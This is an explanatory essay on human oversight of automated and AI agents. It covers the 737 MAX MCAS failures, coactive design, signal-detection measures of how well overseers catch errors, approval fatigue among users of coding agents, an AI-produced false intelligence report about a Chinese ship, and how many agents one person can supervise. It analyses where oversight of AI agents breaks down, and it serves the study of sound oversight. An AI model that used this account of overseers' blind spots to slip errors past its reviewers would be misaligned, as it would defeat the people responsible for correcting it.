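Auto GCAS and MCAS could both overrule a pilot's handling of the aircraft, but they differed in ways that matter for any agent with this much authority. Auto GCAS acts only when a crash is seconds away, so a pilot who is still able to fly loses little when it intervenes. MCAS could act on an otherwise healthy aircraft because a single instrument was wrong. Auto GCAS makes one manoeuvre and hands back control, whereas MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it. False alarms can easily destroy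 more aircraft than a system saves. If a system saves one aircraft in a million flights but intervenes wrongly once in 100,000 flights, and one in five wrong interventions is fatal, it destroys two aircraft for each one it saves.

The crashes also weaken the case for relying on a human check. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction and correct it within seconds. But it had left the system out of the pilots' manuals, and the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, which made the cause harder to identify. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motor that MCAS used and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and switched off the motor too, but they were flying too fast to turn the manual wheel that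 should have replaced it. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

People did rescue one of the three flights, and the 737 MAX case is more complicated than good pilots against bad software. It is still strong evidence against giving a machine authority to act on one unchecked sensor while counting on people to catch its mistakes. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, lets MCAS act only once for each high-nose event, and limits its force so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

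### Redesigning the overseer's job

Most of an agent's work differs from a dive towards the ground because a person often has time to think and there is no simple test of whether the agent is right. For these cases, the critics would change the conditions in which people oversee the agent.

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators where that is impractical. Bainbridge added that if people have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Mitchell and colleagues collect many other measures. A reviewer might write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that the agent's answer does not sway them. Employers can rotate staff, enforce breaks and schedule regular work without AI. They can also make sure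 that the person who approves an agent's work does not profit from approving it.

One of the most useful proposals is to plant known errors in the agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. Suppose an agent makes a serious error once in 10,000 actions and a reviewer sees 200 actions a day. The reviewer will see a real error about once every 50 working days. That is too rare to keep them in practice or to measure how well they catch errors. One planted error a day would give them about fifty times as many chances. A reviewer who missed several in a row could be given a rest or retrained. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted might reduce this problem, though they could still come to treat a real error as another test.

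These measures have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that early evidence suggests users dislike systems that make them think harder. Research on other kinds of work supports several of the measures, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them together on people who oversee agents.

Passi and Singh give more of the responsibility to organisations. They want developers to let a user click on part of an agent's output and see the steps behind it. They also want employers to specify who may halt an agent or revoke its access, and to give those people the time and training to do it.

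Green would put the main check before anyone uses the system. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and supply evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. Green wrote this for government offices, but the same requirement would have suited the 737 MAX. Boeing would have had to put ordinary crews in a simulator, fail the sensor, set off all the warnings together and count how many crews recovered. Institutions can fail at this too. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the 737 MAX after delegating much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees.

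## The case for partnership between person and machine

The Lion Air pilots had the power to stop MCAS but did not know it existed, and MCAS was not built to treat their corrections as a sign that its sensor was wrong. Giving the pilots more authority would not have helped them understand the fault, and giving the software more would have made things worse. People who favour partnership think many failures are like this, and that safety depends on whether designers have provided for what person and machine need from each other.

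Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, start from how people work together. Participants in a joint activity agree, often without saying so, to pursue shared goals, clear up misunderstandings and warn the others before dropping out. Even drivers on a motorway have such an agreement. A driver rushing someone to hospital may break the usual rules, but turns on the hazard lights to warn others.

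Autopilots often give the crew no early warning of trouble. If ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot can keep the aircraft level by compensating more and more, and the crew may not find out until the autopilot is close to its limit. They then have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues object that it tends to go off too early or too late, because the right moment depends on the situation.

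They did not think engineers were close to solving such problems. At best, they wrote, agents might one day be team members in the way that "a young child or a novice can be". Language models have since made machines much better at conversation, but that alone doesn't enable an autopilot to judge when a crew needs to know about the ice.

### What it means to depend on each other

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) turned these ideas into a method for engineers. In it, *capacity* means everything required to do a task alone, including knowledge, skill, energy and time. Someone who lacks part of it depends on help. A blind person, for example, may rely on a guide dog to get around. But the dog does not know where the person wants to go, so relying on it creates a new need for the person to direct it. *Interdependence* is the set of relationships through which both sides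 manage such needs.

Some of these needs are hard, meaning the task cannot go ahead without help, and others are soft, meaning help only makes the work faster or more reliable. The search robot can explore the east wing without being told that a neighbour saw the casualty in the west wing an hour ago, but it would do better with that information. Designers who only divide tasks between person and machine will tend to miss the soft needs. Johnson and colleagues suspect that handling soft needs well is what separates great teams from good ones, though they offer this as an observation rather than a measured result.

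The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the US military first released in 2021, similarly defines a team as an interdependent group whose members have their own roles and a common goal. Under this definition, an AI system can be a member if it takes on a role and works interdependently with the others, and teammates need not be equals. The National Academies also point out that joint performance can depend heavily on how much control the AI system has, when it has that control, and how authority is distributed.

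### Observability, predictability and directability

Suppose rubble blocks the corridor to the east wing. The search robot can steer around obstacles, but it can't reliably tell whether it could drive over this heap. The commander can often tell from a picture. Johnson and colleagues take this problem from a 2001 thesis by Terrence Fong, whose robot sent its operator a photograph and a yes-or-no question. They identify three properties that this kind of help requires.

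*Observability* means that each side can see what it needs to know about the other, the task and the surroundings. The commander needs a clear picture of the rubble. Seeing the robot's belief about the casualty's location would also help, since a risky climb makes more sense if the probability that the casualty is in the east wing is 0.97 than if it is 0.6. The robot needs some way to tell whether the commander has seen its question. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a brigade commander telephoned a staff member to check that he had noticed an update on their shared display, because the display could not show who had seen the update.

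*Predictability* means that each side behaves regularly enough for the other to plan around it. If the robot sometimes asks about doubtful rubble and sometimes drives over it, the commander can never safely look away. The commander also has to know what the robot will do if its question goes unanswered. Fong's robot waited and then made the decision itself, which is fine if the operator knows how long it will wait. Klein and colleagues warn that making agents more adaptable can make them less predictable. For example, a robot that learned to ask fewer questions under one commander could surprise the next one.

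*Directability* means that each side can influence what the other does. If the commander answers that the rubble is impassable, the answer has to change the robot's route, not just appear in a log. Influence can also be a warning or a suggestion, although getting an agent to weigh a suggestion properly is harder than getting it to obey a command. The robot should also be able to influence the commander, for instance by warning them to keep a firefighter out of a room where it detects dangerous heat.

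Johnson and colleagues aim for just enough of each property to support the relationships the designer has chosen, because more isn't always better. A robot that asks a ten-second question every 30 seconds takes up a third of the commander's time, and three such robots take up all of it.

People who want a human in command have reason to want these properties too. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) consider all three crucial to making a system transparent enough to oversee.

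### A robot, an operator and a hose

Johnson and colleagues used their method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and attach a hose to a tap. DARPA delayed all signals by at least half a second and limited bandwidth to encourage autonomy. Johnson's team was willing to accept a penalty for using more bandwidth so that its operator could take part in the work.

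For each step, the team listed what the robot could do, what the operator could do, and how either could help the other. In simplified form, part of the analysis for the hose task looks like this:

| Step | Robot | Operator | What the team provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its balance while walking | Can do it | Can hardly help, because of the delay | More reliable walking software |
| Recognise the hose | Cannot do it | Can do it easily | A virtual hose that the operator drags onto the real one in the video |
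| Position the hand | Can do it, but unreliably | Can do it, but unreliably | Both options, and a virtual arm that turns red if a position is out of reach |
| Check the grip | Cannot do it | Can do it with a good view | A 3D view that the operator can move around the hand |

The virtual hose provided both observability and directability. As errors built up in the robot's estimate of its own position, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one on the screen. The operator could see this drift and corrected it 34 times by dragging the virtual hose back.

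The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and replaying it. This kept failing because the robot could not check its own grip and the replay gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then let the operator pause the sequence and change, repeat or skip a step. In the five hose runs, the operator used about 50 recorded sequences and intervened in half of them. Eight still failed, but the operator found another way each time.

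Johnson's team placed first of 26 with 52 of a possible 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the method, because the winners may simply have been better engineers, and nobody ran their robot through the whole contest both with and without the operator's tools. The failed replays are more convincing, since the same team saw the same step fail without the operator and succeed much more often with the operator involved. Even so, this was a simulation in which a skilled operator attended to one robot. Mussi and colleagues, who want people and AI systems to learn from each other in running railways, power grids and airspace, acknowledge that real examples remain limited.

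### Teaming in aviation rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, classifies AI systems by their relationship to the person who uses them. Its 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization lists four levels:

| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | The system gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions |
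| 1 | Augmentation and assistance | The system supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decisions |
| 2 | Cooperation or collaboration | The system decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Advanced automation | The system may operate with little or no human intervention in real time |

Within Level 2, a system cooperates when it helps the person reach the person's own goal, and collaborates when the two pursue a shared goal. The search robot would be at Level 1 if it only drew a map for the commander, at Level 2 if it chose a wing and went in while the commander watched, and at Level 3 if it did so with nobody watching. In this scheme, therefore, a person still oversees a machine teammate.

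EASA is still developing its guidance. The 2024 edition of its concept paper on AI covered Levels 1 and 2, and a proposed third edition adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. Unmanned Airspace reports that the agency's first formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, addresses Levels 1 and 2, and that a second, to follow in 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

### Dividing moral decisions

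Partners have to settle who decides what. One option is for the agent to make routine decisions and hand the morally difficult ones to the person. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, tested this with 72 people in a simulated office fire. Each participant and a robot worked together to rescue victims, facing decisions such as whether to send in firefighters for someone critically injured.

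The robot scored the moral sensitivity of each decision from 0 to 6, using formulas that the researchers had fitted to ratings from 54 other people. Suppose the building is dangerously hot and the victim is far from the source of the fire. If $R$ is the number of minutes before the building may collapse, the score for sending in a rescuer is

$$M = 6.47 - 0.05R$$

The rescue decision scores 3.97 with 50 minutes left and 5.47 with 20 minutes left. Every participant worked with two versions of the robot. The less autonomous version handed decisions that scored above 3.5 to the person, and the more autonomous version handed over only those above 5. With 50 minutes left, only the more autonomous robot would make the rescue decision itself. With 20 minutes left, both would hand it over. Participants could always take a decision back or give it to the robot.

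The less autonomous robot handed over 71 percent of its decisions and the more autonomous one 19 percent, yet only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference. Among those who did, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the other, and five had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement. The stated preferences support this only weakly, because a split at least as uneven as 22 to 11 would occur about 8 percent of the time if people chose at random. Participants' behavior is better evidence, because they significantly more often overrode the more autonomous robot's choice of who should decide. They also rated that robot slightly lower for moral trust (5.44 against 5.81 out of 7), but not significantly lower for competence.

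The researchers also scored "meaningful human control" by measuring factors such as participants' awareness of the situation, understanding of the robot and sense of responsibility, and taking the lowest result. The average was 51 percent with the less autonomous robot and 47 percent with the more autonomous one. This small difference is partly built into the measure. The researchers thought the robot should hand over decisions that scored above 4.2, so participants lost marks if they failed to take back such decisions when the more autonomous robot kept them, whereas the less autonomous robot handed them over itself.

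Participants took back only 27 percent of the missed decisions, which suggests that a partnership will work poorly if it relies on people to notice which decisions they should claim. They took back more when the robot listed the possible consequences of each option than when it showed which features had produced the score or gave no extra information.

None of this shows that either arrangement is safer. Most participants rescued every victim, and the robot's autonomy did not measurably change the number rescued. The participants were also mostly young, highly educated people playing a game, and real firefighters might want a different arrangement.

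### Is "teammate" the wrong word?

According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the disagreement over whether computers should be partners or tools dates to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider imagined a partnership between people and computers while Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to extend human abilities under human control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman sides with Engelbart.

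In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman objects to calling computers teammates because they are never legally or morally responsible for anything, and the word confuses people about who is. Neil Armstrong had plenty of automation when he landed on the Moon, but he was in charge, and the Lunar Module was not his partner. Shneiderman also thinks the metaphor leads to bad designs, because designers imitate people instead of using what computers do well. One team wanted a rescue robot to send text messages describing what its camera showed, when the operator could have learned more, and faster, from the video. Shneiderman prefers words such as "supertool" and "tele-bot", a device that a person controls even if much of it is automatic.

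Shneiderman is right that the machine cannot take the blame, but interdependence, as Johnson and colleagues define it, doesn't require a responsible machine. In one of their examples, a railway engine and a cargo wagon need each other to deliver freight because the wagon holds the freight and the engine moves the wagon, yet no one would hold the wagon responsible. A commander who insists that the search robot is a tool will still need a picture of the rubble, and will still need the robot to ask before driving over it. Shneiderman's own example of the Mars rovers is similar. The rovers detect obstacles and move partly by themselves while dozens of people on Earth direct them, so their designers had to work out what each side needed from the other, whether or not they called it a partnership.

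This reply supports the design method, but the word "team" could still do harm by making people seem less responsible. In Nyilasy and colleagues' loan experiments, participants held the human more responsible when the other team member was an AI, which is some evidence against this worry. But every version described a team, so the experiments did not test the effect of the word. Researchers could test it by describing the same accident to two groups, calling the machine a teammate in one version and a tool in the other.

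Calling a robot a "teammate" may also create false expectations. A commander may assume that it will mention smoke on the stairs, as a firefighter would, even if nobody programmed it to. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the debate "quite sterile" and prefer "sidekick". More usefully, the psychologist Nancy Cooke, quoted in *Tools or Teammates?* (McCarthy, 2023), suggests thinking of machine teammates as members of another species. People who work with guide dogs already do this. They trust the dog with kerbs and traffic, and learn what it cannot do, such as read street signs.

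## Do people notice when the agent is wrong?

All three views of the overseer depend on how often people notice an agent's errors. Measuring this requires both the share of errors people catch and the share of correct actions they wrongly stop, because an overseer could catch every error by stopping everything, or never interrupt good work by stopping nothing.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A *hit* is a wrong decision that the overseer stops, and a *miss* is a wrong decision that gets through. A *false alarm* is a sound decision that the overseer stops. The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions the overseer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions they stop.

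Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and its overseer catches 70 percent of the errors but also stops 5 percent of the sound decisions. The overseer catches 7 errors, misses 3, and stops about 50 sound decisions, so only about one intervention in eight is right. This overseer is fairly good at telling errors from sound decisions, but there are 99 sound decisions for every error, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than caught errors.

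As the agent becomes more accurate, a smaller share of the overseer's interventions are right. If only one decision in 1,000 is wrong and the overseer is as perceptive as before, about one intervention in 72 is right. An overseer with that record might reasonably start to distrust their own suspicions and intervene less.

Signal detection theory, the standard psychological model of such judgments, separates how well people can tell errors from sound decisions from how readily they intervene. In its simplest version, sound decisions look suspicious to varying degrees, which follow a bell curve. Errors follow a second bell curve, shifted towards greater suspicion. The overseer intervenes whenever suspicion passes some threshold. For the overseer in the example, the two curves are about 2.2 standard deviations apart. With that skill held fixed, moving the threshold changes the results a great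 deal:

| Threshold for intervening | Errors caught, of 10 | Sound decisions stopped, of 990 | Interventions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4.4 | 10 | 31% |
| Medium | 7 | 50 | 12% |
| Low | 9.1 | 198 | 4% |

The best threshold for stopping the agent depends on how much worse a missed error is than a needless stop. A study that reports only how many errors people caught can't show whether they could tell when the agent was wrong or just distrusted everything it did.

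People also seem to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. An agent that can kill people should fail far less often than once in 100 cases, so its failures may be even easier to miss.

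### What automation does to awareness

Recognising an error also requires some grasp of the situation. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a simulated navigation task. Some did it by hand. Others used an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. Depending on the condition, the system offered advice, acted only with their consent, acted unless they vetoed it, or did everything itself. The consent condition puts the person in the loop, and the veto condition puts them on the loop. The system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

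Participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had worked with heavy automation could still report the basic facts, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that this was most likely because people had shifted from actively working things out to passively taking them in, and that keeping some control reduced the loss. This supports Bainbridge's worry about people who only watch. But the experiment measured how quickly people recovered from a failure, and overseers often have to notice the failure first, without any alert.

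In a later meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) statistically pooled the results of 18 experiments to test whether more automation does more damage. They ranked each system by its *degree of automation*, which rises as the machine takes over later stages of a task (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) or does more of the work within a stage.

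With more automation, people performed better and had less to do while the machine worked, but when it failed, they had poorer situation awareness and performed worse by hand. This harm seemed most likely when the machine chose the action instead of only analysing information. The search robot would be choosing the action if it showed the commander an arrow pointing east, and only analysing information if it showed a map with a probability on each wing. A commander with the map still has to think about where to send people, and so may notice when a probability is wrong.

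Eighteen experiments is a small base for such a general rule, and some researchers doubt that it applies in places like nuclear control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, and that nobody can deduce how people will perform in them from such experiments. That is a good reason not to expect an effect of the same size in a control room, but a weaker reason to expect none, since real operators spend far longer watching than volunteers do.

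### When the pair does worse than the machine

Many more studies have tested whether a person and an AI system make better decisions together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each scored the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like an overseer in the loop.

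On average, the human-AI pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 standard deviations. If accuracy on these tasks were all that mattered, it would usually have been better to use the stronger of the two alone.

The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people. Where the AI outperformed people, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI. One research team in the sample ran several tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, and two of them show the contrast:

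| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough estimate of the difference assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are unrelated, and that people keep any answer on which both agree. Exactly one of the two would then be right on about 36 percent of the bird pictures and 48 percent of the reviews. To reach the scores in the table, people would have had to side with the right one in about 86 percent of those bird cases, but only 60 percent of those review cases. Always siding with the AI in those review cases would have been right 69 percent of the time. In reality, hard cases tend to be hard for both, so these figures are only a guide.

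Human judgment most often made the AI's answers worse on tasks where machines are better than the available people. This complicates human oversight, because organisations tend to automate those tasks.

The pairs did better on tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image. They scored 0.19 standard deviations above the better of the person or the AI alone, although the data are also compatible with no gain. The only three experiments that gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance showed a similar gain, with even more uncertainty.

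Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using 420 mostly newer papers. Human-AI pairs again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Results were better in experiments that divided the work, which fits the partnership view, but those experiments may differ in other ways too. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, though the agreement with the 2024 result makes a serious mistake less likely.

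Results from medical diagnosis are more hopeful. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, in an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of doctors and AI systems outperformed groups of only doctors or only AI systems, because the two make different errors, which tend to cancel out. This benefit depends on the doctors forming their own views, because an overseer who reads the agent's answer first may come to share its errors.

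### Accuracy and safety

An overseer and an agent together can be safer than the agent alone even when they score worse. In the example of 1,000 decisions, the agent alone is right 99 percent of the time and makes 10 harmful errors. The overseer cuts these to 3 but also blocks about 50 sound decisions, so the pair handles only about 94.7 percent of cases correctly, which would count as a loss in a meta-analysis.

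The overseer prevents 7 errors but causes about 50 needless stops, so it does more good than harm if an error is more than about seven times as harmful as a needless stop. When a software agent is about to wipe a database, a needless stop wastes a minute and an error may destroy a company's records, so the overseer is well worth having. For a robotaxi in fast traffic, where stopping is dangerous, the same overseer might do more harm than good.

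Conversely, an overseer and an agent can be more accurate together than the agent alone, but less safe. This would happen if the overseer corrected 20 spelling mistakes in the agent's reports but persuaded it to give one fatal dose of a drug. The meta-analyses pool results from fake reviews, bird pictures and medical images, and mostly count each error equally. They are good evidence that people often misjudge when to overrule an AI, but they can't show whether people catch the errors that matter most.

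### People who supervise software agents

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93 percent of permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that an overseer is careless. If 5 percent of an agent's requests are bad, an overseer who stops exactly those requests approves 95 percent. An overseer who stops 5 percent at random also approves 95 percent, but lets nearly every bad request through. To tell the two apart, someone has to determine which requests were bad.

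Interviews and field studies provide more detail about what users check. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced programmers who trusted an agent's plan and its passing tests, and who sometimes relied on it too much when working slightly outside their expertise, for instance in an unfamiliar programming language. This is risky because people are most likely to hand work over where they are least able to check it. The interviews cannot show how many errors get through as a result.

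Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week, looked for undesirable behaviour and wrote feedback on it. At that minimum, the tutors would read 40 conversations a week. If every student had one conversation a week, about three-quarters would go unread, and even alert tutors would miss any errors in them.

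The tutors found the work repetitive and disliked not knowing whether their feedback made any difference. The researchers added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to look at, which made the task more stimulating, and a way to share cases with each other, which the tutors valued. But the tutors still doubted whether their work mattered. This uncertainty probably affects detection as well as morale, since a reviewer who never learns which interventions were right can't adjust their threshold for intervening. The study had eight tutors and didn't count the errors they missed, so it is better evidence about what oversight is like as a job than about how well people do it.

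Organisations can also let software choose which decisions a person sees. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 medical audits, such as checking whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan. The agent gave a verdict and stated how confident it was, and a rule then either accepted the verdict or sent the case to a clinician. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. Meeting a 76 percent reliability target required human review of 39.2 percent of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6 percent with Sonnet 5.

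Two agents with the same leaderboard score can therefore need different amounts of oversight. The agent that flags its doubtful cases more reliably wastes less of the reviewer's time. But an error the agent makes with full confidence may never reach a clinician. The framework also assumes a model of the human reviewer, so these percentages don't show how many errors real clinicians would catch in the cases they receive.

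### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, while the US was at war with Iran, a Chinese ship was nearly boarded after a false report that it carried nuclear components passed through several people before anyone noticed the error. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, a special operations analyst questioned a chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst had AI write this up in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the report went out to other parts of the military. Armed personnel then prepared to board the ship.

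Officials did not look more closely at the report until just before the planned operation, according to CNN's story as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the operation stopped. One of CNN's four unnamed sources said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

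Keating considers this a textbook example of automation bias. That seems right for the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's answer. It fits the people who received the report later less well, because they seem to have learned only at the end that AI was involved. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work in a familiar format, and a commander can hardly allow for an AI system's weaknesses without knowing that one wrote the report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, points out that bad analysts have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

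It is unclear who caught the error and why they looked. The rules may have required a review of the evidence before any boarding, someone who knew the ship may have found the claim odd, or an officer may have had a hunch. A required review would have a decent chance of catching the next false report, but an officer might not have a hunch again. It is also unclear how many people read the report without objecting, which would help show how easy the error was to miss.

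Even a full account would describe only one error that people caught, and working out how often people catch errors also requires counting the ones they missed. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for independent investigations that would look for missed errors. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they want inspectors general to establish whether other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting have gone undisclosed.

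Their letter also cites a US strike on Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The bombs hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children, according to Keating, who adds that the platform's exact role is still in question. If the reports are accurate, any count of misses should include the Minab strike along with the Chinese ship.

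### An experiment that could settle the question

A convincing experiment would put trained overseers on full-length shifts and show them an agent's real errors at the rate they occur in practice. Researchers could take several months of decisions from an agent already in use, such as one that reschedules trains, and have independent experts determine which were wrong. Professional controllers would then oversee a replay of those decisions at the original pace, eight hours a day for several weeks.

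Planting extra errors would take fewer resources, and it is a sensible way to keep overseers in practice. But measuring overseers this way would probably overstate how often they notice the agent's own errors, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common, and an error a researcher invents may be easier to spot than one the agent makes itself.

The main obstacle to measuring how often overseers notice errors is the number of shifts required. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong and an overseer sees 400 decisions a shift, an error turns up about once every two and a half shifts. Estimating a detection rate of around 70 percent to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 errors, and therefore about 200 shifts. Twenty overseers could do that in ten shifts each, although differences between them would call for more. If only one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the same precision takes 2,000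 shifts, or roughly nine years of one person's work.

The researchers would randomly assign controllers to groups. One group would approve every decision, another would watch and intervene, and a third would write down their own decision before seeing the agent's. Other groups could test whether explanations help. The researchers would count each group's hits and false alarms by hour and by week, and estimate the harm that the missed errors and needless stops would have caused. They would compare these results with the agent's record without an overseer. A replay can't reproduce the fear of a real collision, so they would also want to check the results against incident records from live operations.

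If people still caught 70 percent of the agent's errors in the eighth hour of the last week, with few false alarms, the case for keeping a person in charge would be much stronger. If they caught only 20 percent, they would miss eight errors in ten, and an organisation that had planned for three in ten would need to make the agent itself safer or keep it away from decisions that can kill people.

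## Can one person keep up with many fast agents?

An overseer can only catch errors in decisions they have time to look at. People often build autonomous agents so that one person can run several of them, but each agent then gets only a fraction of that person's attention. Robotics researchers have a measure of how many agents one person can manage.

### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of agents one person can serve. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build it from two quantities. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long an agent does acceptably well while nobody attends to it. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. Fan-out (FO) is

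$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose a search robot explores for nine minutes and then needs one minute of the commander's help. While the commander helps one robot, nine others can be exploring, so the fan-out is 10. If the commander could help in 30 seconds, the fan-out would be 19.

A higher fan-out isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that designers can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down, because the robot then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A commander can also shorten interaction time by thinking less about each problem.

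The formula is exact only if the robots are alike, their requests never overlap, and the commander notices each request immediately and switches to it without losing time. Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction to take more effort as robots are added, because the commander has to remember what each one was doing.

Measured values vary a lot with the task. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 1.66 for robots that could not plan and 2.30 for robots that could. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier simulated search in which adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight.

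### Waiting for help

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each search robot waits two minutes before the commander gets to it, the fan-out falls from 10 to 4.

In a test of this, 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Waiting reduced the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent in the busier of two sessions, depending on the software. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that anything was wrong, compared with 35 seconds in queues while the operator dealt with another drone.

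One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes to relieve them. Its users became fixated on perfecting the schedule, lost track of the drones and could not effectively control even four. Another version armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Its users had less to do, but unnoticed problems still reduced predicted capacity by 36 percent. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

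People can also misjudge how long an agent can work without attention. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can run alone from how long its operator thinks it can. A commander who checks every four minutes on robots that can run alone for nine has a fan-out of 5 instead of 10. In their study, the two most common older models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

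By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest useful team is always at least as big as the fan-out. When requests come irregularly, an operator with exactly the fan-out number of robots is sometimes idle and can use that time to handle an extra robot. This makes sense if waiting is harmless. A robot surveying a field loses only a few minutes, but a drone heading for a missile battery may be destroyed while it waits.

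### Seventy assistants and 3,000 robotaxis

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. The assistants answer requests rather than watching the vehicles continuously, and the vehicle treats each answer as advice.

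Waymo has not published how often its vehicles request remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office questioned, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose this. The request rates below are therefore illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that each request takes 30 seconds, that requests come at random, and that each assistant has their own 43 vehicles.

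| Requests per vehicle per hour | Share of time the assistant is busy | Average wait for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 8 seconds |
| 2 | 72% | 38 seconds |
| 2.5 | 90% | about 2 minutes |
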